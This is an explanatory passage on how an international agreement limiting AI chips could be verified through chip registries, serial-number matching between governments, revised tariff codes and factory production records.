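Grunewald and Aird designed their registry to enforce American export controls, but suggested that their measures could also become part of broader efforts to limit the spread of AI chips. An agreement between states would require more from the records. Under export controls, the United States can decide alone which chips to register and whom to tell, but the parties to an agreement would have to decide together.

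Value totals would be of little use for checking each party's declared holdings. The parties would need counts by model, and preferably serial numbers, from every country that makes or reships the hardware. They might not have to share complete lists, because existing cryptographic methods let two governments find the serial numbers that appear in both databases without disclosing the rest. That would ease worries about exposing customers to a rival, but it can't reveal a chip that is missing from both databases.

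An agreement to limit AI hardware could also make better tariff codes easier to obtain. States that had already agreed on which hardware to limit would have a shared definition to propose and less reason to object to it. The 2028 edition of the HS, for example, divides plastic waste into hazardous, controlled and other waste to match the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous waste. The wait would still be long. The convention's parties agreed on their plastic-waste categories in 2019, almost nine years before the matching codes take effect.

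Customs records would also have two large gaps. Accelerators that entered a country before the new reporting began would have no serial numbers on file, so the parties would have to start with an inventory of existing data centers. Chips made and used in the same country never cross a border. In China, which makes its own AI chips, inspectors would need production records from the factories.
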